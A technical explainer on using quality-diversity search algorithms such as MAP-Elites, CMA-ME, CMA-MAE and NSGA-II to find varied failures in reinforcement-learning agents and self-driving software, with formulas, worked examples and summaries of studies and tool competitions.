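### Descriptors that work for any task

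All the descriptors so far require someone who understands the task. In a later journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues try to do without that knowledge. They let the simulation vary at random and run each scenario repeatedly, then use those runs to define a general behaviour space for any task. Repetition makes this possible because it produces several trajectories per scenario, and a program can measure how much they differ without knowing whether they are landings or taxi rides.

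The article compares two quality-diversity algorithms with an existing policy-testing tool on three environments. The 2024 paper reported a significant increase in the number of faults, but the article claims only that quality-diversity search improves the variety of faults "without significantly reducing fault discovery". It also reports that the search doesn't necessarily need domain knowledge, a weaker claim than that general descriptors work as well as hand-made ones.

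In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to several policies instead of several runs. They wanted scenarios that expose weaknesses in any policy for a given game, so they ran 15 trained policies on each candidate scenario. One descriptor is how much the policies' observations differ from each other as they play. The other is how confident the policies are at the start, which depends on how strongly each one prefers a single action. The failure score is the share of policies that fail within ten steps, or zero if all fail, since the scenario may then be impossible.

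To check whether the grid added variety, Betten and colleagues compared its archive with a list of the 2,500 highest-scoring scenarios, chosen without cells. They had 20 other policies play both sets and counted the different observations per scenario. The count was higher for the archive than for the list in Space Invaders (about 31 versus 2.3), Asterix (15.0 versus 10.6) and Seaquest (16.2 versus 11.3), but lower in Breakout (12.2 versus 14.4). Breakout is the simplest of the four games, and Betten and colleagues suggest either that the two descriptors capture little of its variety or that the list was already varied.

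In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91 per cent of all the passes on the list of highest-scoring scenarios, which was chosen without cells. The list therefore consisted largely of scenarios that this policy could handle and the others couldn't. In the archive, the passes were spread almost evenly over the 20 policies. The approach requires 15 runs for every candidate and 15 good policies, which a tester with one finished agent may not have.

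### Learned descriptors

A program can also learn descriptors from the runs themselves. The AURORA algorithm and related methods train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The input can be the last state of a run or the whole trajectory, and the compressed numbers serve as the run's descriptor. Two runs are close together when the network compresses them to similar numbers.

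A different approach starts from the occupancy measure, which is the share of time an agent spends in each combination of state and action. For a lander, one entry might be the share of time it spends low, tilted to the left and firing its main engine. Feiden and Garcke divide the possible combinations into 501 bins, count how often a run visits each, and use the resulting histogram as the descriptor. The choice has a theoretical justification. If x(s, a) is the share of time spent in state s taking action a, then

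π(a | s) = x(s, a) / (sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′)

recovers the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The occupancy measure therefore describes a policy completely, apart from states it never reaches and provided that its choices depend only on the current state.

In Feiden and Garcke's clearest experiment, a particle had to find its way around two walls. They ran each version of the search ten times. It solved the maze in all ten runs with a hand-made descriptor (the particle's last position) and in all ten with the histogram. It succeeded in four runs with snapshots of the trajectory, three with AURORA, and two with a control that put solutions into cells at random. On another task, in which a four-legged robot had to walk around a trap, all five versions succeeded every time, including the one with random cells. A tester could use the same control. If random cells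 yield failures that are just as varied by some independent measure, her descriptors aren't contributing anything.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compress the occupancy measure much further, to four numbers. The calculation begins with D random cosine waves, where D is 100 in their experiments. For a state s and an action a, the i-th wave has the value

φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) × cos(wᵢ · [s, a] + bᵢ)

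where [s, a] is the list of numbers describing the state and the action, and wᵢ and bᵢ are random but stay fixed throughout the search. The program then averages each wave over the run, with a discount γ of 0.999 per step:

ψ = (1 − γ) × [φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

It averages ψ over several runs of the same policy. Two policies that visit similar states and act similarly there get similar averages on all 100 waves. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that, as the numbers of runs and waves grow, the distance between two policies' lists of averages approaches the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between their occupancy measures.

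A hundred numbers are still too many for a grid, so the program finds the four directions in which the policies found so far differ most, giving more weight to high-scoring policies. It scales each direction so that 90 per cent of the policies lie between −1 and 1, and divides it into ten bins. The program recalculates the directions five times in 500 iterations, as the search finds new behaviour.

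Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared methods on six simulated robot tasks by sorting each method's policies into a grid based on hand-made descriptors. AutoQD had the highest QD-score on all six, even though one of the other methods had used those descriptors in its search from the start. AutoQD scored about twice as much as that method on a simulated ant and more than three times as much on Bipedal Walker. By other measures, it did worse on two tasks. On one, it collected many ways of sliding slowly along the ground, and on the other it concentrated on the feet and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis think AutoQD settled early on movements that were stable and easy to find, and that four dimensions left little room for other movements.

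These experiments evolved policies for a fixed task, whereas a tester holds the policy fixed and varies the scenario. The theorem about recovering a policy from its occupancy measure is of little use to a tester, who has only one policy. The measure still records which states a run visited, but not their order, so braking before a bend and braking after it can look alike. It also gives little weight to the crash. In a run of 1,000 steps with AutoQD's discount, the last ten steps make up about 0.6 per cent of the average. Two runs that differ only in the final second, when one car goes off to the left and the other to the right, would almost certainly share a cell. A tester could adjust for this by embedding only the last part of each run. The extra weight on high scorers could also cause problems, because a tester's high scorers are the worst failures, and small variations on one severe crash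 could come to define all four axes.

Learned descriptors remove the need to design measurements for each new agent and avoid the risk of looking only for differences that someone already had in mind. The tester still has to set the number of dimensions and the scale at which two states count as similar.

Learned descriptors also make the archive much harder to read. From a filled cell in the lander's grid, a developer can learn that the craft came down fast and well to the left of the pad, and start work from there. In AutoQD's grid, a filled cell means only that a weighted sum of 100 averaged cosines fell between two values, so someone has to watch the run to find out what happened. An empty cell is even harder to interpret, because there is no run to watch and no simple way to judge whether any scenario could fill it. Coverage figures also can't be compared between searches with different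 axes, which is why Feiden and Garcke compared only the best solutions, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used hand-made descriptors to score their results.

When a tester has to explain the failures to someone else, it makes sense to search with two descriptors she can put into words, then apply a learned embedding to the stored runs. If the embedding splits the runs in one cell into two distant groups, she can watch a run from each and work out which measurement she left out.

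## Choose the search algorithm

After settling the scenarios, score and descriptors, the tester chooses how the search will propose new scenarios. Plain MAP-Elites copies an elite and adds random noise of a fixed size to every parameter. Nikolaidis points out that this treats every direction of change as equally promising. Even if a tighter third bend has pushed the car further out in each of the last twenty mutations, the next mutation is as likely to loosen the bend as to tighten it.

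Fixed noise also makes extreme descriptor values hard to reach. In a descriptor that combines many parameters, high and low values cancel out. The average distance between randomly placed objects hardly varies for the same reason. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark around this effect in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*. Its two descriptors each add up half of the parameters. Even with the best of the 101 mutation sizes they tried, MAP-Elites filled only 40 per cent of the cells when there were 20 parameters and 16 per cent when there were 100.

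The cheapest remedy is a better mutation. Vassiliades and Mouret take two elites, θ₁ and θ₂, and create

θ′ = θ₁ + σ₁ × (noise in every parameter) + σ₂ × z × (θ₂ − θ₁)

where z is a random number and the two σ values set the step sizes. If both elites have a tight third bend, θ₂ − θ₁ is close to zero there, so the new road mostly keeps the bend. This line mutation needs no extra runs and almost no computation.

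### CMA-ME

CMA-ME (Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites) uses its earlier results to set the direction and size of its mutations. It does this with the method of CMA-ES, one of the strongest optimisers for problems without gradients. CMA-ES samples a batch of candidates from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the best. It also widens the distribution along the directions in which the best candidates lay. For example, if roads with a longer second segment and a tighter third bend keep scoring well, the next batch will mostly vary those two features together.

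Fontaine and colleagues kept this method and changed the ranking. In CMA-ME, each cloud belongs to an emitter, and several emitters take turns adding to one archive. An improvement emitter ranks candidates that fill empty cells above those that beat an existing elite. It orders the first group by score and the second by how much they beat the elite, and leaves out all other candidates. If no candidate in a batch changes the archive, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

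The nine-cell grid of roads shows how much the ranking matters. Suppose an emitter proposes four more roads:

| Road | Cell | Failure score | Effect on the archive | Rank by score | Rank by improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3–4 turns, sharp | 2.7 | beats E by 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
| K | 1–2 turns, sharp | 2.2 | beats F by 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| L | 5 or more turns, sharp | 1.2 | fills an empty cell | 3 | 1 |
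| M | 3–4 turns, gentle | 0.6 | fills an empty cell | 4 | 2 |

CMA-ES would move towards J, the worst failure so far. The improvement emitter moves towards L and M, although the car passes on both.

Whether that is a mistake depends on the problem. On the benchmark with 100 parameters and a score that rises smoothly to a single peak, CMA-ES reached 99.9 out of 100 but filled only 7 per cent of the cells. The improvement emitter reached 98.7 and filled 21 per cent. The random-direction emitter, which ranks candidates by how far they move along a randomly chosen direction in descriptor space, reached 98.2 and filled 28 per cent.

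The result was different when Fontaine and colleagues searched for ways to play the card game Hearthstone. Each solution was a neural network with 104 parameters, which they scored over 200 games. After 50,000 networks, the best from CMA-ME won 64 per cent of its games, against 49 per cent for MAP-Elites and 43 per cent for CMA-ES. They suggest that CMA-ES did worst because the score was deceptive, rewarding aggressive play that wins a few games early on but leads the search away from better strategies.

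### CMA-MAE

Road J also illustrates a weakness of CMA-ME. Its cell may allow a failure of 3.5 metres, but the emitter sees a gain of only 0.1 and leaves. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, slow this down by giving each cell a threshold t, which starts at a minimum score. The emitter ranks candidates by f − t, the amount by which they beat the threshold. Whenever a candidate with score f beats it, the threshold rises:

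t ← (1 − a)t + a × f

The rate a lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three roads land in the same cell one after another, with scores of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, and the threshold starts at 0. If a is 0.5, the first road beats the threshold by 2.4 and raises it to 1.2. The second beats it by 1.3 and raises it to 1.85, so the third beats it by only 0.75. Other rates give these improvements:

| a | First road (2.4) | Second road (2.5) | Third road (2.6) | Final threshold |
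|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.26 | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

When a is 0, the improvement is the score, so the search becomes CMA-ES and pursues the worst failure. When a is 1, the search behaves like CMA-ME if the starting threshold is low enough for new cells to rank first. At values in between, the emitter stays in a promising cell for a while before moving on. For instance, a harmless road that scores 1.0 in an unvisited cell would outrank the third road at a = 0.5 but not at a = 0.1.

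When a is below 1, a road can beat the threshold and still be milder than the one already in the cell. With a = 0.5, the threshold after the second road is 1.85, so a road scoring 2.0 would replace one that scored 2.5. The program therefore has to store the best solutions separately, as *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out.

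The threshold also solves the problem of failures that all score the same, such as runs that hit a time limit. Once CMA-ME has filled nearby cells with such runs, no new one can beat an elite, so its emitters keep restarting. In CMA-MAE, the threshold rises a little with every visit, so a time-out in a rarely visited cell counts as a bigger improvement than one in a crowded cell. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that when every solution scores the same and 0 < a < 1, the search moves towards the cells it has visited least. Nikolaidis considers this critical for finding different types of failure.

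The comparison used a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The first three rows are for the benchmark whose descriptors are sums of parameters, and the last is for a simulated arm that has to reach as many positions as possible. The figures are coverage in per cent.

| Task | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites with line mutation | CMA-ME | CMA-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single smooth peak | 51 | 60 | 43 | 83 |
| Many false peaks | 48 | 57 | 53 | 80 |
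| Mostly flat score | 47 | 52 | 35 | 79 |
| Robot arm | 74 | 76 | 76 | 79 |

On the smooth peak, CMA-ME did worse than plain MAP-Elites, although it had won on the same kind of benchmark with 500 by 500 cells, probably because a coarse archive changes too fast for the emitters to adapt. This is a concern for testers whose budget allows about 250 cells. Once Fontaine and Nikolaidis had adjusted a for the number of cells, CMA-MAE performed about the same whatever that number was.

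They also found that the exact rate mattered little in long searches. On the smooth peak, rates from 0.001 to 0.1 gave between 76 and 83 per cent coverage, compared with 6 per cent at a rate of 0 and 44 per cent at a rate of 1. The rate matters more in short searches. If 20 candidates with the same score land in a cell, a rate of 0.01 moves the threshold only 18 per cent of the way to that score, while a rate of 0.1 moves it 88 per cent of the way. A tester with few runs per cell should therefore start near 0.1, the value Nikolaidis used to find failures in human-robot teams.

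### Several kinds of emitter at once

Cully (2021), in *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites*, avoids choosing one emitter by running four types together. Three come from CMA-ME: improvement, random-direction, and an optimising emitter that ranks by score alone. The fourth reproduces MAP-Elites with line mutation. Whenever one of the 12 active emitters stops, the program fills its place with the available emitter that has the highest value of

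R + ζ × √(log T / N)

where R is the share of the emitter's recent candidates that entered the archive, N is how often the program has selected it, T is the total number of selections, and ζ is a small constant. The second term gives rarely tried emitters another chance.

On six tasks with 36 to 100 parameters, the mixture usually matched or beat the best single type on QD-score. Cully concludes that it is at worst equivalent to the best competitor, but MAP-Elites did significantly better on the robot arm in his test. He suspects that line mutation suits the arm because a weighted average of two good arm positions is usually another good one.

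The program favored some emitter types mostly in the first 2,500 generations, then used all four about equally. A fixed, equal mixture reached similar scores but took longer. At 600 runs per generation, those 2,500 generations took 1.5 million runs. A tester with 5,000 runs would finish after eight generations, before the program could learn much about its emitters, so she might as well use an equal mixture from the start.

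### Gradients and their substitutes

A gradient gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter, so a program that has gradients can predict the effect of a small step before simulating it. Differentiable quality diversity is the case where gradients exist for both the score and the descriptors. In their 2021 paper on this problem, Fontaine and Nikolaidis create candidates with the step

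θ′ = θ + c₀∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + c_k∇m_k(θ)

A positive c₀ pushes the scenario towards failure, while the other coefficients push each descriptor up or down. CMA-MEGA draws the coefficients from a Gaussian and adapts that Gaussian by ranking candidates as CMA-ME does. With two descriptors, it has only three coefficients to learn, however many parameters the scenario has.

On the adding-up benchmark with 1,000 parameters and a smooth peak, MAP-Elites and CMA-ME each filled about 1 per cent of the grid, line mutation filled 14 per cent, and CMA-MEGA filled all of it. A version of MAP-Elites that followed only the gradient of the score found a nearly perfect best solution but filled less than 2 per cent, so CMA-MEGA's breadth came from also following the descriptors' gradients. CMA-MEGA was less dependable on a task with generated images. Its basic version filled 9 per cent of the grid, while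 CMA-ME filled 26 per cent. CMA-MEGA performed best only after the researchers replaced its update step with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

Simulators rarely provide such gradients. A driving score depends on many interactions between the agent and its surroundings, and collisions are binary. Some descriptors also change in jumps. For example, moving one point of a road slightly usually leaves the number of turns unchanged but occasionally adds one. An image classifier is an exception, because the tester can differentiate its confidence with respect to the image.

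Without exact gradients, the tester can estimate them by changing the parameters slightly and comparing the results. For a scenario with 50 parameters, changing them one at a time takes 50 extra runs per gradient. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined estimates from random changes with those from a critic, a network that predicts the reward an action will lead to. The combination did about as well on QD-score as PGA-MAP-Elites, an established algorithm for evolving policies, but estimating the descriptors' gradients used up much of the budget. The paper also evolved policies, and this kind of critic is less useful to a tester, because she needs to know how changing the road would affect the reward, and the critic only predicts the effect of changing the action.

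She can also train a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the score and descriptors from the scenario parameters. The search fills a temporary archive using these predictions, which take almost no time, and then simulates a sample of the scenarios in it. The real results are added to the real archive and the network's training data, and the cycle repeats. At first the search favors scenarios that the network mispredicts, but simulating them provides the training data to correct those errors. The network also supplies approximate gradients, which makes CMA-MEGA and related algorithms usable. The network saves simulation runs only if it can learn from few examples, which is difficult when there are many parameters or when small changes in the scenario change the score abruptly.

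### Searching inside a generative model

When no one can write down rules for a plausible scenario, a tester can train a generative model on real examples. The model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a scene, and the search mutates the vector. *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (2020) introduced this approach, called latent space illumination, and applied it to video-game levels. The archive arranged the levels by the number of enemies and the amount of open sky, and all of them resembled human-designed levels. In later work on a cooking game, Nikolaidis and his collaborators found a kitchen in which every object stood along a narrow corridor, so that one cook blocked the other. The model had learned corridors from human designs, and the researchers had not asked for them.

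The same training limits the failures that a search can find. A road model trained without temporary lane markings will probably not draw any, so the archive can't include the car's failures on them. Even when a model can produce a kind of scene, its latent space may be arranged so that a search rarely reaches it, a possibility that Fontaine and Nikolaidis raise for generated faces. Repairing a scene to make it valid may also remove whatever caused the failure.

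Moving further out in latent space doesn't solve this. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that searches that went too far from the centre produced distorted, unrealistic images. They suggest keeping vectors at a distance of √d from the centre, where d is the number of entries in the vector, which is about 22.6 for 512 entries. This limit keeps the images plausible but may exclude unusual scenes that are still realistic. A tester who relies on a generative model should therefore also run a smaller search on hand-written parameters and check whether the model can reproduce the failures it finds.

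### Many descriptors

CMA-MAE has trouble when there are many descriptors, because each cell then covers a huge region. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (ICLR 2026), Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues ran CMA-MAE with ten descriptors and 10,000 cells. Eventually, each batch of 540 candidates landed in only about 30 cells. CMA-MAE applies the same threshold to every candidate in a cell, so the emitter gets no information about which of them is closer to unexplored regions.

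Discount Model Search replaces the separate thresholds with a small neural network that takes the descriptors and outputs a threshold. Two roads in the same cell can therefore have different thresholds. The network trains on targets that follow CMA-MAE's update rule. It also trains on the centres of empty cells, with the minimum score as the target, because otherwise it gives arbitrary, high thresholds in places the search hasn't reached.

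The table gives percentage coverage on the adding-up benchmark with 100 parameters and a smooth peak. The cells differ from row to row, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Descriptors | MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites with line mutation | CMA-MAE | Discount Model Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 60 | 81 | 96 |
| 10 | 2 | 29 | 7 | 89 |
| 20 | 36 | 66 | 9 | 96 |
| 50 | 41 | 56 | 24 | 87 |

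With ten or more descriptors, even line mutation beat CMA-MAE by a wide margin. Training the network added about nine minutes to the whole search with ten descriptors, which is negligible if each simulation takes a minute. However, this benchmark is designed to crowd solutions into a small part of descriptor space, which is the problem the algorithm addresses. On a task that needed fine improvements in score, Tjanaka and colleagues found no significant advantage over CMA-MAE, and they suspect that small errors in the network's thresholds disturbed the ranking.

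They also let the user define cells by example. In one experiment, each of 10,000 landscape photographs was the centre of a cell, and the search generated faces of hikers to match them. Cells like these would be easier to read than a list of forty coordinates, but Discount Model Search filled only 3.8 per cent of them. Plain MAP-Elites and its line version filled 5 to 7 per cent by using latent vectors far outside the range on which the image model was trained. High coverage in latent-space search can therefore be a sign of unrealistic scenes.

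### Matching the algorithm to the test

Most of these comparisons used far more runs than a tester can manage. Cully's searches took 12 million runs each, or about 23 years on one machine at a minute per run. The comparisons also evolved controllers, images or mathematical solutions instead of looking for an agent's failures. They don't show that an adaptive emitter helps within 5,000 runs, so MAP-Elites with line mutation is a sensible default when runs are limited.

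The number of parameters matters because CMA-ES has to estimate how every pair of them varies together. That takes 55 numbers for a road with ten parameters, but about 42 million for a latent vector of 9,216. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left CMA-ME and CMA-MAE out of their comparison at that size. Simplified versions store much less, and Nikolaidis reports that they perform nearly as well as the full algorithm in many domains.

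The limits in the table below are rough judgements based on these experiments. When runs are noisy, the tester also needs to re-test as described earlier.

| Algorithm | Simulation cost | Scenario parameters | Noise | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites with line mutation | suits a few thousand runs | best with tens | easy to combine with re-testing | not needed |
| CMA-ME | needs tens of thousands of runs and a fine grid | up to a few hundred | average several runs per candidate, since a lucky elite blocks its cell | not needed |
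| CMA-MAE | needs tens of thousands of runs, on a coarse or fine grid | a few hundred, or thousands in simplified versions | a lucky run raises the threshold only partly, but can still become the stored elite | not needed |
| Multi-emitter search | needs hundreds of thousands of runs to learn which emitters to use | up to a few hundred | luck can also mislead the choice of emitter | not needed |
| CMA-MEGA | suits fast simulations with built-in gradients | thousands | poor, because noise also distorts estimated gradients | required |
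| Surrogate model with any of these | suits simulations that take minutes or longer | as many as the network can learn from few runs | train it on averaged results | supplies approximate ones |
| Discount Model Search, for ten or more descriptors | needs as many runs as CMA-MAE, plus minutes of training | up to a few hundred | tried only on tasks without noise | not needed |

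## Test driving software

Most evolutionary tests of driving software use NSGA-II instead of the algorithms described so far. NSGA-II optimizes several failure scores at once and returns a set of trade-offs between them. It also produces variety, but in the scores rather than in descriptors the tester has chosen.

### Several scores at once

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeats a test that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues designed for a pedestrian warning system. The system should warn the driver when a pedestrian is inside a rectangular area in front of the car. The search uses NSGA-II to minimise three separate quantities: the pedestrian's distance from the car, the pedestrian's distance from the warning area, and the time to collision. Ghazal and colleagues instead combine similar measures into a weighted sum with fixed weights.

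To compare scenarios without weights, NSGA-II uses Pareto dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous by every score and more dangerous by at least one. Here are four invented scenarios, scored by distance, time to collision and the car's speed:

| Scenario | Closest distance to the pedestrian | Shortest time to collision | Speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 m | 1.4 s | 20 km/h |
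| Q | 1.5 m | 0.8 s | 35 km/h |
| R | 2.0 m | 1.6 s | 60 km/h |
| S | 1.8 m | 1.5 s | 30 km/h |

Q dominates S, since the car in Q comes closer, has less time and drives faster. P, Q and R don't dominate each other, so NSGA-II ranks all three first and S second. It fills the next generation from the top rank down. If a rank has more scenarios than there are places left, NSGA-II keeps the ones whose scores are furthest from their neighbours' scores, as measured by crowding distance.

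The tester therefore gets slow near misses at half a metre as well as fast ones at two metres. But they may all happen on the same foggy street, because crowding distance depends only on the scores. MAP-Elites with weather and street shape as descriptors would keep a scenario for each combination of the two.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues later added decision trees, which learn which ranges of scenario parameters tend to produce critical runs and direct the search there. Zohdinasab and colleagues contrast this with DeepHyperion, which tries to test every region. They also point out that the trees can describe a failure only by the scenario's parameters, not by how the car behaved. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) uses a different classifier for the same purpose. Its test of a parking system has three parameters: the car's speed,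 the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts moving. A developer can understand a dangerous region defined by three such parameters, but would struggle to understand one defined by the twenty coordinates of a road with ten control points.

### Failures that need two functions

Modern cars combine several assistance functions. Cruise control may command acceleration while emergency braking commands deceleration, and the software must prioritize one command. Each function can work correctly alone but fail in combination with the others. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) cites a 2018 paper in which Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues used many-objective search to look for such failures.

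A tester could give every pair of functions its own failure score. But five functions make ten pairs, and Pareto dominance is of little use with ten scores. If the scores are independent, the chance that one of two random scenarios dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for three scores, so almost every scenario gets the top rank.

One remedy is to keep the best scenario for each score. The result resembles a MAP-Elites archive with one cell per suspected failure. The tester has to know which failures to suspect, whereas a grid of descriptors can also find failures no one suspected.

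More elaborate versions don't always work better. MORLOT combines many-objective search with reinforcement learning to train a program to change the traffic while the tested car is driving. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a replication, didn't confirm that MORLOT beats random testing. It attributes this to how MORLOT frames testing as a learning problem, which kept the program from learning much within the time budget.

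### Novelty as one of the scores

AsFault, an early road generator, discarded roads that were too similar to others but did not reward differences. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems*, made difference a score in its own right. Their tool, AmbieGen, runs NSGA-II with two scores. One is how far the agent departs from its expected behaviour, and the other is the scenario's Jaccard distance from a reference scenario:

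distance = 1 − (elements in both scenarios) / (elements in either scenario)

Suppose two roads have five segments each and share three of them. Together they contain seven different segments, so their distance is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

Simulating a scenario can take several minutes, so AmbieGen guides the search with a simplified model of the agent and runs the resulting tests in the simulator. For lane keeping, *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes a model in which the car is a point and the road is a line without lanes. The search can try many roads this way, but it will miss failures that depend on the camera image.

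Humeniuk and colleagues compared this version with random search and with a search for failures alone, using a thermostat, an obstacle-avoiding robot and a lane-keeping car. Both evolutionary versions found more severe scenarios than random search. The version with the novelty score found more varied scenarios than the search for failures alone, at similar severity. In two hours of simulator testing, AmbieGen found an average of 14 failures of the car and 9 of the robot.

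This suggests that rewarding novelty reduces severity only slightly, at least under the simplified model. But the novelty score compares scenarios, not failures, so the car may make the same mistake on two very different roads. Because the score measures distance from a single reference, two roads can also both be far from it and still resemble each other.

A later generator based on AmbieGen, presented in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024), prioritizes severity over diversity. In each round, it selects 3,000 roads by failure score and another 2,000 by diversity. The roads with high failure scores had jagged segments, so the developers had to add a smoothing step. A diversity score would not have revealed this problem, since jagged roads can differ from each other as much as smooth ones do.

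### What won the competitions

Annual competitions let research groups test their road generators on the same cars. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) describes the first edition to measure diversity by coverage of a feature map, a grid of descriptor cells. Six tools generated roads for two driving agents in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. One agent, BeamNG.AI, is the simulator's own driver and is given the whole road in advance. The other, Dave-2, is a neural network that steers from camera images.

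The organisers borrowed the feature map from DeepHyperion. Its two axes, each divided into ten intervals, were the number of compass directions the road covered and how much the steering angle varied. They calculated both only for the 60 metres of road around the point where the car left its lane, so that a harmless bend at the start of a long road would not make two identical failures look different. Diversity was the number of cells a tool had filled with failures, divided by the number that at least one tool had filled. It made up 60 per cent of the total score, and the speed of generating roads and the share of valid roads made up 20 per cent each.

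AmbieGen won on both agents. On BeamNG.AI, WOGAN, a tool that generates roads with a neural network, triggered more failures than AmbieGen but filled only about 46 per cent of the cells, compared with AmbieGen's 58. WOGAN would have ranked ahead of AmbieGen on that agent if only failures had counted. The score also rewarded valid roads, which had an odd effect on Dave-2. The tool EvoMBT got 0.200 points because all its roads were valid, although its diversity rounded to zero, while AdaFrenetic covered slightly more of the map but got only 0.044.

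*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) dropped the other two parts and ranked tools by coverage alone. It also added maximum curvature and the car's mean lateral position as descriptors, which raised the number of cells from 100 to 10,000. The winner, CRAG, sets the lengths and curvatures of road segments with a combinatorial model instead of an evolutionary algorithm.

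The organisers noticed that coverage followed the number of failures and took this as a sign that the tools had found quite diverse failures. A simpler explanation is that the grid had 10,000 cells and CRAG found only about 43 failures per run on BeamNG.AI, so even fairly similar failures would rarely share a cell. The final ranking of all six tools matches their ranking by number of failures on BeamNG.AI. The coarser 2022 map could separate a tool that found many similar failures from one that found varied failures, but the 2023 map probably couldn't.

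In a 2025 competition at another conference, described in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025) gave five tools a different task. The tools received 32,580 roads that a car had already driven, split into 36 test suites. They could learn from 80 per cent of each suite and then had to pick failing roads from the rest. About 80 per cent of the roads chosen by the best tool, ITS4SDC, were failures, compared with 38 per cent for random selection.

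| Year | Task | Measure of diversity | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | generate roads | coverage of 100 cells | AmbieGen |
| 2023 | generate roads | coverage of 10,000 cells | CRAG |
| 2025 | select existing roads | average curvature | ITS4SDC |

Birchler and colleagues found no clear difference in diversity between the tools. However, they describe their diversity measure as the average curvature of the selected roads, which reflects how winding the roads are rather than how much they differ. Fifty copies of one winding road would score higher than a mixture of straight and winding ones. ITS4SDC could therefore have selected a much more repetitive set of roads than random selection did, without the measure showing it.

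Neither AmbieGen nor CRAG uses MAP-Elites, so a tool can cover a feature map well without using the map in its search. It is still unclear how much covering different roads helps to find different faults. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* (2022) is a registered report on this question, which means researchers submitted the study plan before they had results.

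### How DeepHyperion chose its descriptors

DeepHyperion's descriptors for roads began as verbal labels. In a pilot study, Zohdinasab and colleagues generated 40 random roads, and each of the four authors looked at 20, so that every road had two assessors. They made up labels for the differences between roads and rated each road from 0 to 5. They then discussed ratings that differed by more than one point and settled on three labels: smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many directions the road covers). In the main study, each author rated another 100 roads alone.

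The researchers then tried several measurements for each label and kept the one that had the highest significant correlation with the ratings over all 440 roads.

| Label | Pilot ratings within one point | Measurement | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 95.8% | radius of the tightest bend | 0.58 |
| Complexity | 87.5% | number of direction changes above 5° | 0.63 |
| Orientation | 89.5% | number of 10° sectors the road covers | 0.66 |

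DeepHyperion used the same method for images of handwritten digits and rejected smoothness as a label for them. Assessors agreed on a digit's smoothness only 66 per cent of the time, and the best measurement of it had a correlation of 0.05 with their ratings.

Developers will understand the name of a descriptor that passes this procedure, which is its main advantage over learned descriptors. The match between descriptor and label is still loose. A correlation of 0.58 means that the radius of the tightest bend accounts for about a third of the variation in the smoothness ratings. The two can disagree, as in the paper's own example of a smooth road with a single very sharp turn. The assessors were also the tool's developers, and other people might have chosen different labels. The procedure also doesn't test whether a label is related to failure, because the assessors rated only the shape of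 the roads.

Two more descriptors, taken from earlier research on driving quality, measure how the car drives. They are the standard deviation of the steering angle and the mean lateral position, which is the car's average distance from the centre of its lane.

DeepHyperion doesn't need the range of each descriptor beforehand. It multiplies each value by a constant, rounds down to get the cell's coordinates, and extends the map whenever a road falls outside it. If the first road lands at (2, 3), the map has one cell. If the next lands at (5, 1), the map grows to cover 2 to 5 on one axis and 1 to 3 on the other, or 12 cells. Coverage falls from 100 to 17 per cent although the search has found something new, so it is a poor measure of progress while the map is growing. For the final comparison, the researchers sorted every tool's roads into a common grid of up to 25 by 25 cells.

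### Ten hours on the road

The system under test was a Dave-2 network trained on drives along 30 random roads. DeepHyperion started from the 24 most varied of 40 random roads and ran for ten hours. Zohdinasab and colleagues repeated this ten times for each of five pairs of descriptors. They ran DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar roads where the car passes on one and fails on the other, for the same length of time.

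| Search | Average number of failures |
|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, turns and steering variation | 139.8 |
| DeepHyperion, turns and tightest radius | 142.9 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and tightest radius | 161.3 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and steering variation | 183.0 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and turns | 213.0 |
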